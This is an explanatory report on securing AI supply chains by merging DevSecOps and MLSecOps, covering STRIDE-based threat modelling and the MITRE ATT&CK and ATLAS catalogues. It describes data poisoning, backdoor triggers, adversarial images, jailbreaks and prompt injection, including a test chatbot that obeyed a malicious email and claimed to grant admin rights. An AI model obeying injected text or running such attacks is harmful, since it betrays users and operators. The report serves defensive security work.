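# Combining MLSecOps and DevSecOps to secure AI supply chains

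## How software and machine-learning systems are built and secured

DevSecOps is the practice of building security into every stage of writing, testing, releasing and running software. MLSecOps applies the same idea to machine learning, where training data and models need protection as well as code. Most AI products, such as chatbots and fraud detectors, need both because they combine a model with ordinary software, and an attacker who gets into one part can often reach the other. Security engineers have therefore begun to combine the two practices into one programme that covers the whole AI supply chain, meaning all the data, models, software, infrastructure and suppliers that an AI system depends on.

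### A software change, from commit to release

DevSecOps and MLSecOps both take their names from DevOps, which joined software development to operations, the work of keeping programs running. DevOps teams share an automated system for continuous integration and delivery (CI/CD), which tests, builds and releases each change. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes how security lagged behind these faster releases while attackers targeted misconfigured cloud resources, insecure dependencies and unvetted packages. Reviews just before release found flaws late, when they cost more to fix. DevSecOps moved the checks towards the start of the work, a change engineers call "shifting left".

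The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a guide to DevSecOps in March 2026 and keeps it open to revision (NIST, 2026). NIST took comments on the current text, *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), until 9 November. NIST's reference model has seven phases: plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy and operate.

When an online shop changes the page where customers enter a delivery address, for example, developers, operations staff and security staff first agree what the page should do and what could go wrong with it. A developer writes the code and commits it, recording the change in a shared repository, and a colleague reviews it. Static analysis (SAST) checks the code for insecure patterns without running it, and a dependency scanner checks the shop's outside packages against lists of known vulnerabilities. The CD Foundation, which supports open-source tools for continuous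 delivery, puts both checks before the build. It also advises teams to generate a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, as early as they can.

The CI/CD system then builds the program and tests it. Dynamic analysis (DAST) probes the program while it runs, and fuzzing feeds it malformed or random input to find crashes. Teams turn some of these checks into security gates, which block any change that fails. A change that passes receives a digital signature, the production servers verify the signature, and monitoring begins. The CD Foundation also asks for a trail from the commit to the artifact (the file the pipeline produced) to the deployment. An engineer who finds a flaw in the running shop can then trace it to the lines of code that caused it.

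### A model, from data to retraining

MLOps adapts this routine to machine learning. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, defines it in *MLOps Overview* (2025) as a set of repeatable processes to build, deploy and continuously monitor models. MLOps covers the data, the software and the model.

To build a fraud detector, for example, a bank's engineers collect past card payments, check the quality of the records and label each payment legitimate or fraudulent. Data scientists compare several algorithms and pick one. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its answers agree well with the labels. The data scientists then test the model on a holdout set, data that played no part in training. *Landseer* (2026), a study of machine-learning defences, lists this test as one of four basic stages, between training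 and deployment. If the scores are good enough, staff approve the new version, and it replaces the old one behind an interface that the payment software calls.

After a fraud-detection model is deployed, customers and criminals change their habits. Incoming payments become less like those in the training set, and the model's accuracy falls. Monitoring detects this drift and prompts manual or automatic retraining. When new data triggers the whole loop without human action, engineers call this continuous training.

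Large language models go through similar stages, but with more owners. One developer trains a foundation model, often on petabytes of text, another fine-tunes it for particular tasks, and a third builds it into an application. The industry calls this work LLMOps, and uses AgentOps for running AI agents, which plan and use tools. The Cloud Security Alliance would treat both as part of MLOps. That sensibly avoids extra terms, but the newer systems do require more tracking. A team that runs an agent must record versions of its prompts, memory and tool connections, because a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

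For security work it helps to cut the process into stages at which somebody can place a control. OpenSSF's white paper, which Evans and Shorov (2025) announced on 5 August 2025, builds on a reference architecture from the telecoms company Ericsson and uses nine:

1. Planning and design: teams set objectives, model the threats and choose controls.
2. Data engineering: engineers collect, clean and prepare datasets, and keep them traceable.
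3. Experimentation: data scientists try out algorithms and settings and log the results.
4. Pipeline development and testing: engineers turn the successful experiment into a repeatable workflow.
5. Continuous integration: automated tests validate each update to code or models.
6. Continuous delivery or deployment: automated workflows package models and move them towards production.
7. Continuous training: new data trigger retraining, validation and redeployment.
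8. Model serving: the model answers requests, singly or in batches.
9. Monitoring: tools and staff watch for drift and poor performance, and retrain or roll back when needed.

The stages do not follow a strict order. Integration tests run throughout, and continuous training happens after monitoring because it repeats the earlier stages. OpenSSF also maps the stages to a list of ten machine-learning risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. In that mapping, supply-chain attacks appear at all nine stages except monitoring.

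### What differs between a program and a model

Programmers write the rules in conventional software, such as one that makes an online shop reject an incomplete address, whereas a machine-learning model such as a fraud detector learns its rules from data during training. Engineers can therefore change a model substantially without changing its code. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, a language model's developer draws 80% of the training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Other proportions would produce a different model from the same program. Code review and static analysis do not cover the training data or what the model learns from it, and machine learning also faces its own kinds of attack. Data poisoning means changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker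 wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Prompt injection, which requires no access to training, is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

Machine learning also changes testing. An ordinary software test feeds in a value and expects one right answer. A model's answers are probabilistic, its performance depends on the mix of inputs, and a tester may struggle to say which cases matter, so a test usually produces a score and somebody must decide what score is enough. OpenSSF warns that many defences also work only with some probability, which favours an attacker who can keep trying. For example, if a filter stops 99% of malicious inputs and attempts succeed independently of one another, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least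 once.

Models are also hard to inspect and repair. A developer can read a faulty function and correct a few lines, but a model's behaviour is spread over a vast number of weights that no code scanner can interpret. The security company Robust Intelligence wrote in *Infusing Security into MLOps* (2023) that bugs in machine learning "can't be patched", only detected. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) gives a more useful description: a security patch may look much like a new model. A team can supply one, but it has to train and test again, and the new version may behave differently in ways unrelated to the flaw.

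Much of DevSecOps depends on commits, which start the checks and give reviewers something to read. With continuous training, a product can change without a commit, as when new payments trigger retraining at the bank. OpenSSF points to slow poisoning, in which manipulated records enter over many cycles and gradually degrade the model. Frequent updates leave little time for manual review, so the white paper recommends automated validation, model versioning and a way to roll back. An AI pipeline therefore has to treat new data much as it treats new code.

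Machine-learning systems still need conventional software security. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) gathers 15 risks and 27 recommended practices from 13 articles. Some of the risks, such as code injection, malicious insiders and vulnerable dependencies, are familiar to software security teams, while those specific to machine learning mostly concern the management of data and models. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) cites research by IBM's X-Force group showing that three commercial platforms, Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud Vertex AI, were vulnerable to attackers with valid credentials. On such a platform, an old problem like a stolen password may give an attacker access to a training set.

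### The AI supply chain

Software engineers use "supply chain" to mean everything that goes into a product, from inside or outside the company, including the tools that build it. The Coalition for Secure AI extended the idea to AI in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain*, which its governing board approved on 12 June 2025. The paper divides the chain into data, model, application and infrastructure, and examines each in two stages. The first, model generation, covers training, fine-tuning and storage. The second, model integration and consumption, covers how a finished model works with applications and users.

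| Part | In model generation | In model integration and consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Web text, labelled examples, fine-tuning sets | Company documents that the application retrieves to answer a question |
| Model | Architecture, earlier checkpoints, pre-trained components | The finished model, and the embedding model that helps to find relevant documents |
| Application | Web crawlers, data-cleaning tools, evaluation code | The user-facing program, and filters on input and output |
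| Infrastructure | Training machines and storage | Serving systems and access controls |

The parts overlap somewhat, since the Coalition counts training data both as a component of the model and as a separate part. Still, the division covers things that an inventory of packages would miss. A business that rents a language model runs most of what is in the right-hand column and depends on what is in the left-hand column, which it cannot see, even though it may regard itself as only a user. A compromise in one part can also affect another. In one of the Coalition's examples, a compromised Python package silently alters training data.

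### Where the word MLSecOps came from

Concern about attacks on machine learning predates the popularity of terms such as MLSecOps. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reported a survey of 28 organisations in which most practitioners had yet to come to terms with such attacks. It also measured the gaps in machine-learning security relative to ordinary secure software development.

Eugene Neelou, co-founder of the security company Adversa AI, says in his slides for *Introducing MLSecOps* (2022) that he coined the term in 2017. Adversa AI (2022) dates the talk to 1 December 2022. The Robust Intelligence post repeated the credit two months later, but its author calls Neelou a colleague, and neither source cites a text from 2017. The written evidence is firmer from 2021, when Kalin and colleagues introduced MLSecOps by analogy with DevSecOps and cited another paper from that year for it. Academics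 also use a rival term, SecMLOps, which Zhang and Jaskolka (2022) presented in *Conceptualizing the Secure Machine Learning Operations (SecMLOps) Paradigm* as MLOps with security considerations added. *SecMLOps* (2026) develops it into a framework that begins with threat modelling, security requirements and policies. Calefato and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition under either name, and noted that practitioners seemed to prefer MLSecOps.

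Vendors did much of the promotion of MLSecOps. Protect AI (2023) opened an online MLSecOps community on 30 March 2023 and said it was ready to lead "a new market segment" of that name. It added a free training course in September 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Adoption lagged behind the publicity. In a poll of one audience at an October 2024 congress of ISC2, the security professionals' association, 14% had MLSecOps in their business and almost half had no plans for it (*Jack of More Trades*, 2024). The audience had chosen to attend an introduction to the subject, so the poll is a poor guide to industry as a whole. In 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI, OpenSSF and the Cloud Security Alliance all published guidance, which moved the subject some way from marketing towards common practice.

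### What merging can mean

Organisations can merge DevSecOps and MLSecOps at one level without merging them at others. For example, they might share a threat model that describes what needs protection, who might attack it, how, and what would stop them. Software engineers already have methods for this, such as the STRIDE checklist of six threats. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *Agentic & ML Security* works by analogy, pairing ten OWASP software weaknesses with machine-learning equivalents, so that broken access control becomes an unrestricted model endpoint. But because the list starts from software weaknesses, it keeps software's categories, and none of its ten entries mentions poisoning or backdoors by name.

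Guidance differs on whether AI and other software should share a pipeline. The US defence department's *CI/CD Pipeline* page states that different types of software, including AI, need different pipelines, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes one pipeline for data and another for models. The CD Foundation, however, puts risk checks on models and datasets in the same early phase as checks on source code. These positions are compatible if a "shared" pipeline means common rules and gates applied across separate pipelines.

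Shared records would extend the commit-to-deployment trail with inventories and signatures for datasets and models as well as packages, so an engineer could find out which data and code produced the deployed model. Shared tests would simulate attacks on the whole product. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a document that a chatbot retrieves and see whether the surrounding application then discloses a customer's record. Testing the model alone or scanning the application's code would not show this.

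Kalin and colleagues divide the work among teams named by colour, as in cybersecurity exercises. A yellow team builds the model, a red team attacks it, a blue team defends it, and mixed teams share knowledge between them. People disagree about whether companies should go further and merge whole departments. OpenSSF takes a less drastic approach and assigns a product security engineer to work with the specialists at each of its nine stages, because it observed that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers.

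## Finding threats to code, data and models with one method

To protect a whole AI product, a team first has to work out what could go wrong with it. Software engineers often do this by drawing a diagram of the system and checking each part against a list of threats. Datasets and models are easy to add to the diagram, but the list needs more work because some attacks on AI change what a model does without breaking into anything.

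### The diagram and the checklist

A data-flow diagram contains four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows that connect them. The team also marks trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts it trusts to different degrees.

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances downloads an open-weight language model, meaning one whose weights anyone may copy. It fine-tunes the model on customer tickets and deploys it as a support agent. The agent consists of the model and some ordinary code. When a customer asks about an order, the model writes a request and the code runs it as a query on the customer database. The company's diagram would show these elements:

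- External entities: the public website that hosts the model, and the customers.
- Processes: the fine-tuning job and the support agent.
- Data stores: the ticket archive, the model store and the customer database.
- Flows in training: the downloaded model enters the model store, the fine-tuning job reads the model and the tickets, and the fine-tuned model returns to the store.
- Flows in use: the agent loads the model, exchanges messages with customers, queries the database and saves each conversation in the ticket archive.

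The company should draw a trust boundary around itself, which the downloaded model and customers' messages cross. It also needs one between the agent and the customer database, even though it owns both, because the agent acts on text that strangers write. It needs a third between the ticket archive and the fine-tuning job. The archive contains customers' messages, so anyone who can open a ticket can write a little of the next model's training data.

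Microsoft developed STRIDE in 1999, according to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, and each of its six threats violates one security property. A reviewer goes through the diagram and asks of every element whether each threat could happen there. For the support agent, the answers might include these:

| Threat | Property violated | Software threat | Model threat |
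|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password | An attacker uploads a doctored model under a name like that of a trusted developer |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters orders in the database | An attacker opens tickets designed to teach the model false refund rules |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee exports records and deletes the log | Nobody can establish which model version and tickets led to a harmful answer |
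| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A faulty web page displays other people's orders | The model repeats an address that it memorised from a ticket |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of traffic blocks the login page | Messages that provoke very long answers use up the model's computing capacity |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A bug gives an ordinary user an administrator's rights | A customer's message makes the agent fetch a stranger's record |

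Most of the model threats fit the old definitions well. The ticket archive is a data store, so a careful reviewer would ask about tampering there even without knowing any machine learning. But the same reviewer might rate a few odd tickets as harmless because they don't know how such tickets can affect a model during training.

### A worked case: detecting pedestrians

*SecMLOps*, which Zhang, Jaskolka and three colleagues published in January 2026, uses STRIDE to review a pedestrian-detection system, then measures attacks on it. The system finds pedestrians in street images for uses such as self-driving cars. The system's diagram has 16 elements: two external entities (the source of raw images and the supplier of pretrained models), four processes, seven data flows and three data stores. A security engineer judged how likely each threat was, a solution architect judged its effect on the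 system, and an MLOps engineer estimated the consequences for operations.

Of the 96 cells in the resulting matrix, six are rated high likelihood, 42 medium and 48 low. Five of the six high ratings concern the source of raw images or the flow that brings them in. The sixth is for denial of service against the deployed detector. Tampering is the only threat rated at least medium for every element, which makes sense for a system that learns from its inputs.

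The team derived ten controls from the matrix, ranging from encryption and multi-factor authentication to input checks. It also wrote a policy covering the model's whole life. For example, each model must have a signed record of its training history, and the engineers must keep a verified clean sample of at least 10% of the training data to help them spot poisoning.

The experiments used CityPersons, a public dataset with 2,975 training images and 500 validation images from 27 cities in Germany. The researchers tried three attacks:

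- Data poisoning moved the labelled centre of a pedestrian onto something else, such as a tree or streetlight, with a probability of 10% for each label.
- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) altered images given to the trained detector. It computes *x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*), where *x* is the image and *L* the detector's error. In other words, it finds out for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase the error, and shifts the pixel that way by a small amount *ε*, here 0.03.
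- DeepFool also altered images, but in repeated small steps towards the nearest point at which the detector's answer changes, and then slightly past it.

Against these they combined four defences. CutMix pastes patches of training images into one another, which dilutes poisoned samples. Early stopping ends training when results on validation data no longer improve. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training set, and distillation transfers what the trained model has learned to another, usually smaller, model. The researchers measured the share of pedestrians that the detector missed, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. For pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, the results were:

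| Attack | Missed without defences (%) | Missed with defences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| Poisoning | 21.7 | 12.8 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 |

The defences helped a great deal, but under the worst combination in the table the detector still missed twice as many pedestrians as it did with no attack. With all three attacks at full strength, it missed about 40%. Several defences usually worked better than one. When the researchers raised poisoning to 15%, the detector missed about 22% with the full set of defences, compared with 30% with early stopping and adversarial training, 35% with CutMix and 40% with distillation. In some cases, though, early stopping with adversarial training did as well as the full set or better.

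Protection also made the detector worse at its ordinary job. The loss in the table is 1.5 percentage points, but it depends heavily on the settings. In a separate comparison, an undefended model settled after 290 passes through the data, with a miss rate of 11.3%. Moderate adversarial training took 320 passes and raised the miss rate to 16.35%, while doubling the level took 450 passes and raised it to 23.65%. At run time, the defended model took 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. Input checks added five to eight milliseconds, and monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor time. The researchers link the slowdown to adversarial training, which is puzzling because such training changes a model's weights without adding calculations. They also report that quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, cut the slowdown to 8% and kept 94% of the robustness.

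This evidence is more about the defences than about STRIDE. No comparison team chose defences without a threat matrix, so it is unknown whether the matrix led to better choices. The tests covered poisoning and altered images at fixed strengths. They did not cover attackers who adapt to the defences, or the threats to confidentiality, accountability and access rights listed in the matrix.

### Two methods called STRIDE-AI

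Mauri and Damiani (2022) adapt the checklist itself in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, which describes STRIDE-AI, a method they first presented in 2021. The analyst starts with assets, such as labelled data or a trained model, and identifies how each could fail. The analyst then matches each failure to a security property and each property to a STRIDE threat. The method keeps the names of the six threats but redefines the properties for machine learning. For example, a training set is confidential if people who observe the model trained on it can infer no more about any entry than they could if a random entry had replaced it before training. For the appliance company, this would mean that the agent reveals no more about a customer's ticket than it would if a random ticket had taken its place.

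Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a solar-power company that predicts equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign their sensor readings, which guards against forgery. But the company's platform adds the training labels later, so the signatures don't stop an attacker from flipping the labels.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, present a separate method under the same name, and they change what the letters mean:

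| STRIDE | New meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A fake service offers free access to a well-known model and records users' code |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants backdoor triggers in training data |
| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Missing logs make a harmful answer impossible to trace |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
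| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Special inputs maximise energy use and delay |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A jailbreak prompt makes a model produce forbidden content |

The new meanings give reviewers concrete things to look for, but they are narrower than the old ones. For example, using a stolen password is also spoofing, but a team that used only the right-hand columns would overlook it. For a product that combines a model with ordinary software, the table works better as an addition to STRIDE than as a replacement.

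The method also ranks threats with the formula *R* = *L* × *I*, where an analyst rates likelihood (*L*) and impact (*I*) from 1 to 5. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12–19 high, 6–11 medium and 5 or less low. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give direct prompt injection as an example of a likelihood of 5, because automated tools make it easy, and poisoning of a model's weights as an example of a likelihood of 1. At that likelihood, weight poisoning always ranks low, even with an impact of 5. A likelihood of 1 may suit a company that trains its own model on a closed network, but it is a poor default for one that downloads weights from a public website.

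The method was tested on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, an open-weight model from Meta. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. The test used 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, each run three times because the model's answers vary. An attack counted as a success if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers classified the answers and settled disagreements by discussion.

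Before any fixes, 80% of the attacks succeeded. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped the emails in tags that identified them as outside text. The success rate dropped to 15%, and the risk score fell from 4 × 5 = 20 (critical) to 2 × 5 = 10 (medium).

The fixes may well have helped, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper does not specify whether the retest used the same 50 prompts. If it did, the defenders had already seen every attack, and reworded attacks might succeed more often. If it used other prompts, a difference in difficulty could account for part of the change. The paper also doesn't explain why direct jailbreaks, which a user types into the chat, fell from 70% to 10% when both fixes deal with retrieved text. The percentages are not exact counts, since three runs of ten prompts give 30 answers, and the reported 85%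 for one category would be 25.5 of them. The paper gives no figures on whether the chatbot still answered ordinary customers properly.

Even if the 15% success rate is accurate, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, so a likelihood rating of 2 out of 5 seems too low.

### Threats by stage, and threats from software

STRIDE is organised around the parts of a system, so it can miss the moment at which a threat arises. OpenSSF's mapping of OWASP risks to lifecycle stages, in the white paper that Evans and Shorov announced, helps to fill this gap and gives an example attack for nearly every entry:

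| Stage | OWASP risks | One of the example attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | All ten | A design without access controls lets an attacker copy the model file |
| Data engineering | Data poisoning, supply chain, model skewing | An insider changes the mix of two data sources from 50/50 to 70/30 |
| Experimentation | Supply chain, transfer learning, model poisoning | A doctored charting package sends out training data |
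| Pipeline development and testing | Data poisoning, supply chain, model poisoning | Corrupted test data lets a bad model pass |
| Continuous integration | Supply chain | The build system fetches a malicious package named like an internal one |
| Continuous deployment | Supply chain, model poisoning | An intruder swaps an approved model for another |
| Continuous training | Data poisoning, supply chain, model skewing, model poisoning | Plausible but unrepresentative data shifts the model a little at each retraining |
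| Model serving | Input manipulation, model inversion, membership inference, model theft, supply chain, output integrity | Repeated queries reveal whether a person's records were in the training data |
| Monitoring | Input manipulation, data poisoning, model skewing, output integrity | Harmless oddities set off so many alarms that staff stop looking |

The change from 50/50 to 70/30 is a good test of a threat model because inspecting the data would not reveal it. Both data sources have passed their checks and no record has changed, so a reviewer has to treat the configuration file as something worth protecting. The table also has a large gap. OWASP's 2023 list has no entry for prompt injection, so a team building the support agent would need to add one. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Threat Model*, a draft open for comment until 17 April 2026, also goes through the lifecycle stage by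 stage.

Checking every element and stage by hand takes time, which makes automation attractive. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds an A to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool use. Several image-reading models list threats from an architecture diagram, and a language model merges their lists. In one example, an image-reading model found only prompt injection before fine-tuning, but afterwards also found a poisoned context and unsafe tool use.

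A few such examples cannot establish how often the system is right. Bandara and colleagues trained the models on about 1,200 synthetic records and set aside a sixth of them for testing, but they don't report how many threats the models missed or wrongly flagged. The error on validation data was up to three times the error on training data, and they acknowledge signs of overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. Real diagrams are messier than synthetic ones, so performance could drop further.

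### Whether the methods find more

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The team used two practice applications with known flaws, a cloud system with seven and a bank with 63, including ten in its AI customer support. They gave diagrams and descriptions of the applications, but not the lists of flaws, to Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool and their own system, ThreMoLIA. ThreMoLIA uses GPT-5 together with STRIDE, OWASP's lists and MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues of attackers' techniques. An expert then decided which flaws the predicted threats covered.

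Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws but none of the ten in the AI customer support. ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65, including all ten. This supports the view that a conventional STRIDE tool overlooks AI threats, but it does not prove that the STRIDE method itself must overlook them. Such tools generate threats from a fixed library, while a person asking STRIDE's six questions about the bank's chatbot might have noticed some of the flaws.

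AI catalogues do not explain the whole difference either. Of the bank's other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA covered 48 and Microsoft's tool 35, so the language model and the extra documents probably helped as well. ThreMoLIA's best score for the bank also merged two sets of results, while Microsoft's tool ran once. The scoring did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could have raised its score by producing a longer list, which somebody at the company would then have to read. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) presents a plan for an experiment, with a pilot, in which participants pick out the realistic threats from a list, with or without help from a language model.

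Language models have done less well at assigning threats to the six letters. The models tested in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the best accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks was 72%. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable. Newer models may do better. Giving a threat the wrong letter also matters less than missing it, if somebody still deals with it.

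### Whether assessors agree

None of these studies measured how often independent assessors reach the same result with an AI version of STRIDE. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge the problem and leave a study with several assessors to future work. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, an older scoring system, for their solar-power case, but warned that its subjective ratings can give inconsistent results.

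The papers seem to disagree even about categories. *SecMLOps* lists manipulated images under both spoofing and tampering. Its text puts the deployed detector at high risk from altered images, but the detector's only high rating in the matrix is for denial of service. For Mauri and Damiani, an attack that slows a model down is a result of tampering, while Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz would call it denial of service. Both labels are reasonable, since tampering is what the attacker does and denial of service is the effect.

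Disagreement about scores has more serious consequences, because companies use scores to decide what to fix first. The chatbot's original score of 20 was critical, but an assessor who rated its likelihood as 3 instead of 4 would have scored it 15, which is only high. Scores depend on an assessor's assumptions as well as temperament. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates an attack that wastes a model's computing capacity as more severe when the attacker does not need special access.

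*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve on simple multiplication. It uses more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to define 29 groups of vulnerabilities, gives severe outcomes extra weight, and adjusts the score for context and technical exposure. Simulations then produce a range of possible scores. A range shows uncertainty better than a single number, but each adjustment adds a judgement that assessors can disagree about. A team would probably gain more from writing down the assumptions behind each rating, so that colleagues can challenge them.

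### Is a jailbreak an elevation of privilege?

Elevation of privilege means doing things the system does not authorise. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz include jailbreaks because a model's safety training also sets limits on its users. The comparison is useful in one respect, as it prompts reviewers to ask what those limits protect.

For the support agent, however, the label would cover two very different events. One customer might get the agent to write a rude poem, which breaks the company's rules for the model but gives the customer no access to any account or record. Another might get the agent to fetch a stranger's address, using the agent's permission to read a record that the customer isn't allowed to see. Training and filters can make both events rarer, but the company can prevent the theft of the address more reliably with ordinary code that restricts every query to the logged-in customer's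 records, even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

In the chatbot test, the chatbot read a malicious email, then replied that it had made the sender an administrator and printed a list of users and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe this as the model executing the attacker's commands. But the chatbot was meant to answer product questions, and their description of the set-up mentions no user database or administrative tool. A language model can easily invent passwords. The attacker gained privilege only if an account changed or the passwords were real, which a tester would have to check. Calling every jailbreak an elevation of privilege is therefore misleading, and the term is best kept for cases in which the surrounding software does something the attacker had no right to do.

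## Linking software and AI attacks into one path

The STRIDE table for the support agent lists each threat separately, but attackers combine them. An attacker who steals an engineer's password might use it to replace the company's model, then ask the new model for customers' addresses. In the table, those steps are spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. A team could rate all three as moderate and assign them to different people without noticing that the first makes the others possible. An attack can also begin with the AI and end in ordinary software, as when a hidden instruction in a document makes an agent send out database records.

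Security engineers call such a sequence an attack path. Each step makes the next one possible, so stopping any step stops the path. To compare several paths to the same goal, engineers draw an attack tree, with the goal at the top and two kinds of branches below it. An OR branch succeeds if any of its parts succeeds, and an AND branch succeeds only if all of them do. In a tree for stealing customer records, "replace the model" and "trick the model" would be alternatives under an OR, while "steal a password" and "upload a doctored model" would go under an AND because both would be necessary.

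### Two catalogues of attacks

A team needs to know what attackers do to draw a useful tree. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, catalogues attacks on ordinary computer systems in ATT&CK and attacks on AI systems in ATLAS. Both catalogues divide attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is a goal the attacker has during an attack, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way to achieve it, such as logging in with a stolen account. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

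The ATT&CK counts below come from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October and cover the Enterprise part of the catalogue, which deals with company networks and cloud services. The ATLAS counts come from MITRE's July data file (2026), except the number of case studies, which comes from CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* and covers the May release.

| | ATT&CK Enterprise, October 2026 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
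|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 227 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 77 |
| Recorded attacks | 57 campaigns | 57 case studies (May) |

ATLAS changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a move to monthly releases and reported more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase. A threat model should therefore state which ATLAS release it is based on.

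MITRE also rates the maturity of each ATLAS technique, on a scale that its *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it. The ratings measure evidence, not difficulty. For example, MITRE rates reading a company's journal articles to learn about its models as only Feasible, although this is easy to do. A Realized technique may have been used only once, against a company with very different defences.

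Many of ATLAS's case studies are tests, although CyberDefenders, a training site for security analysts, describes them as real attacks on real systems. Of the first 13 entries in MITRE's file, nine are exercises and four are incidents, one of which security researchers discovered. In another incident, two people in China deceived a tax office's facial-recognition system and collected $77 million through fake invoices.

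### Where the catalogues overlap

ATLAS includes all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had before April 2026 and links each to its ATT&CK counterpart, so a team can describe one attack path with both catalogues. ATLAS also adds two tactics. "AI Model Access" covers the levels of access an attacker can gain to a model, from sending it questions to reading its weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model to practise on.

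Two case studies combine software and AI steps. In 2020 Microsoft's AI red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. According to MITRE, the team used a valid account and took data out, then crafted inputs to fool the model, both offline and against the live service. CyberDefenders describes what appears to be the same exercise as an attack through the model's query interface alone. A limit on queries might stop the attack CyberDefenders describes, but it would not stop someone who logs in and copies the data.

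The other case began with a misconfigured code repository at Clearview AI, which makes facial-recognition software. Anyone could register an account, and a researcher who did so found working credentials and the keys to cloud storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE says an attacker with access to training data could make the deployed model misidentify people. It doesn't report that anyone did this, which would also have required permission to change the files.

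The links between the catalogues need some upkeep. In April, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", but ATLAS still had the single tactic in July. A team that combines the catalogues has to decide which new tactic each ATLAS Defense Evasion technique belongs to.

ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI, though often as the attacker's tool rather than the target. The security company SCYTHE points to two techniques in the April release, "Generate Content" and "Query Public AI Services". The October release added more techniques, which MITRE describes as "AI-focused and AI-enabled", and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government infrastructure. ATLAS is still the better place to look up attacks on a model.

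The team still needs its diagram because the support agent's database access depends on the company's own design. Neither catalogue shows whether the agent's account can read every order or only the current customer's. The catalogues also leave out failures without an attacker, such as a model that gives wrong refund advice because the rules have changed, and they contain little about unpublished attacks.

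The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that teams assess ATLAS as a shared vocabulary, because without one they overlook risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". Teams can also treat a catalogue as a checklist. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, warns in its *Blog Posts* that matching a company's alarms to ATT&CK techniques does not show how well the alarms work. Its Attack Flow tool connects evidence from an incident into a sequence.

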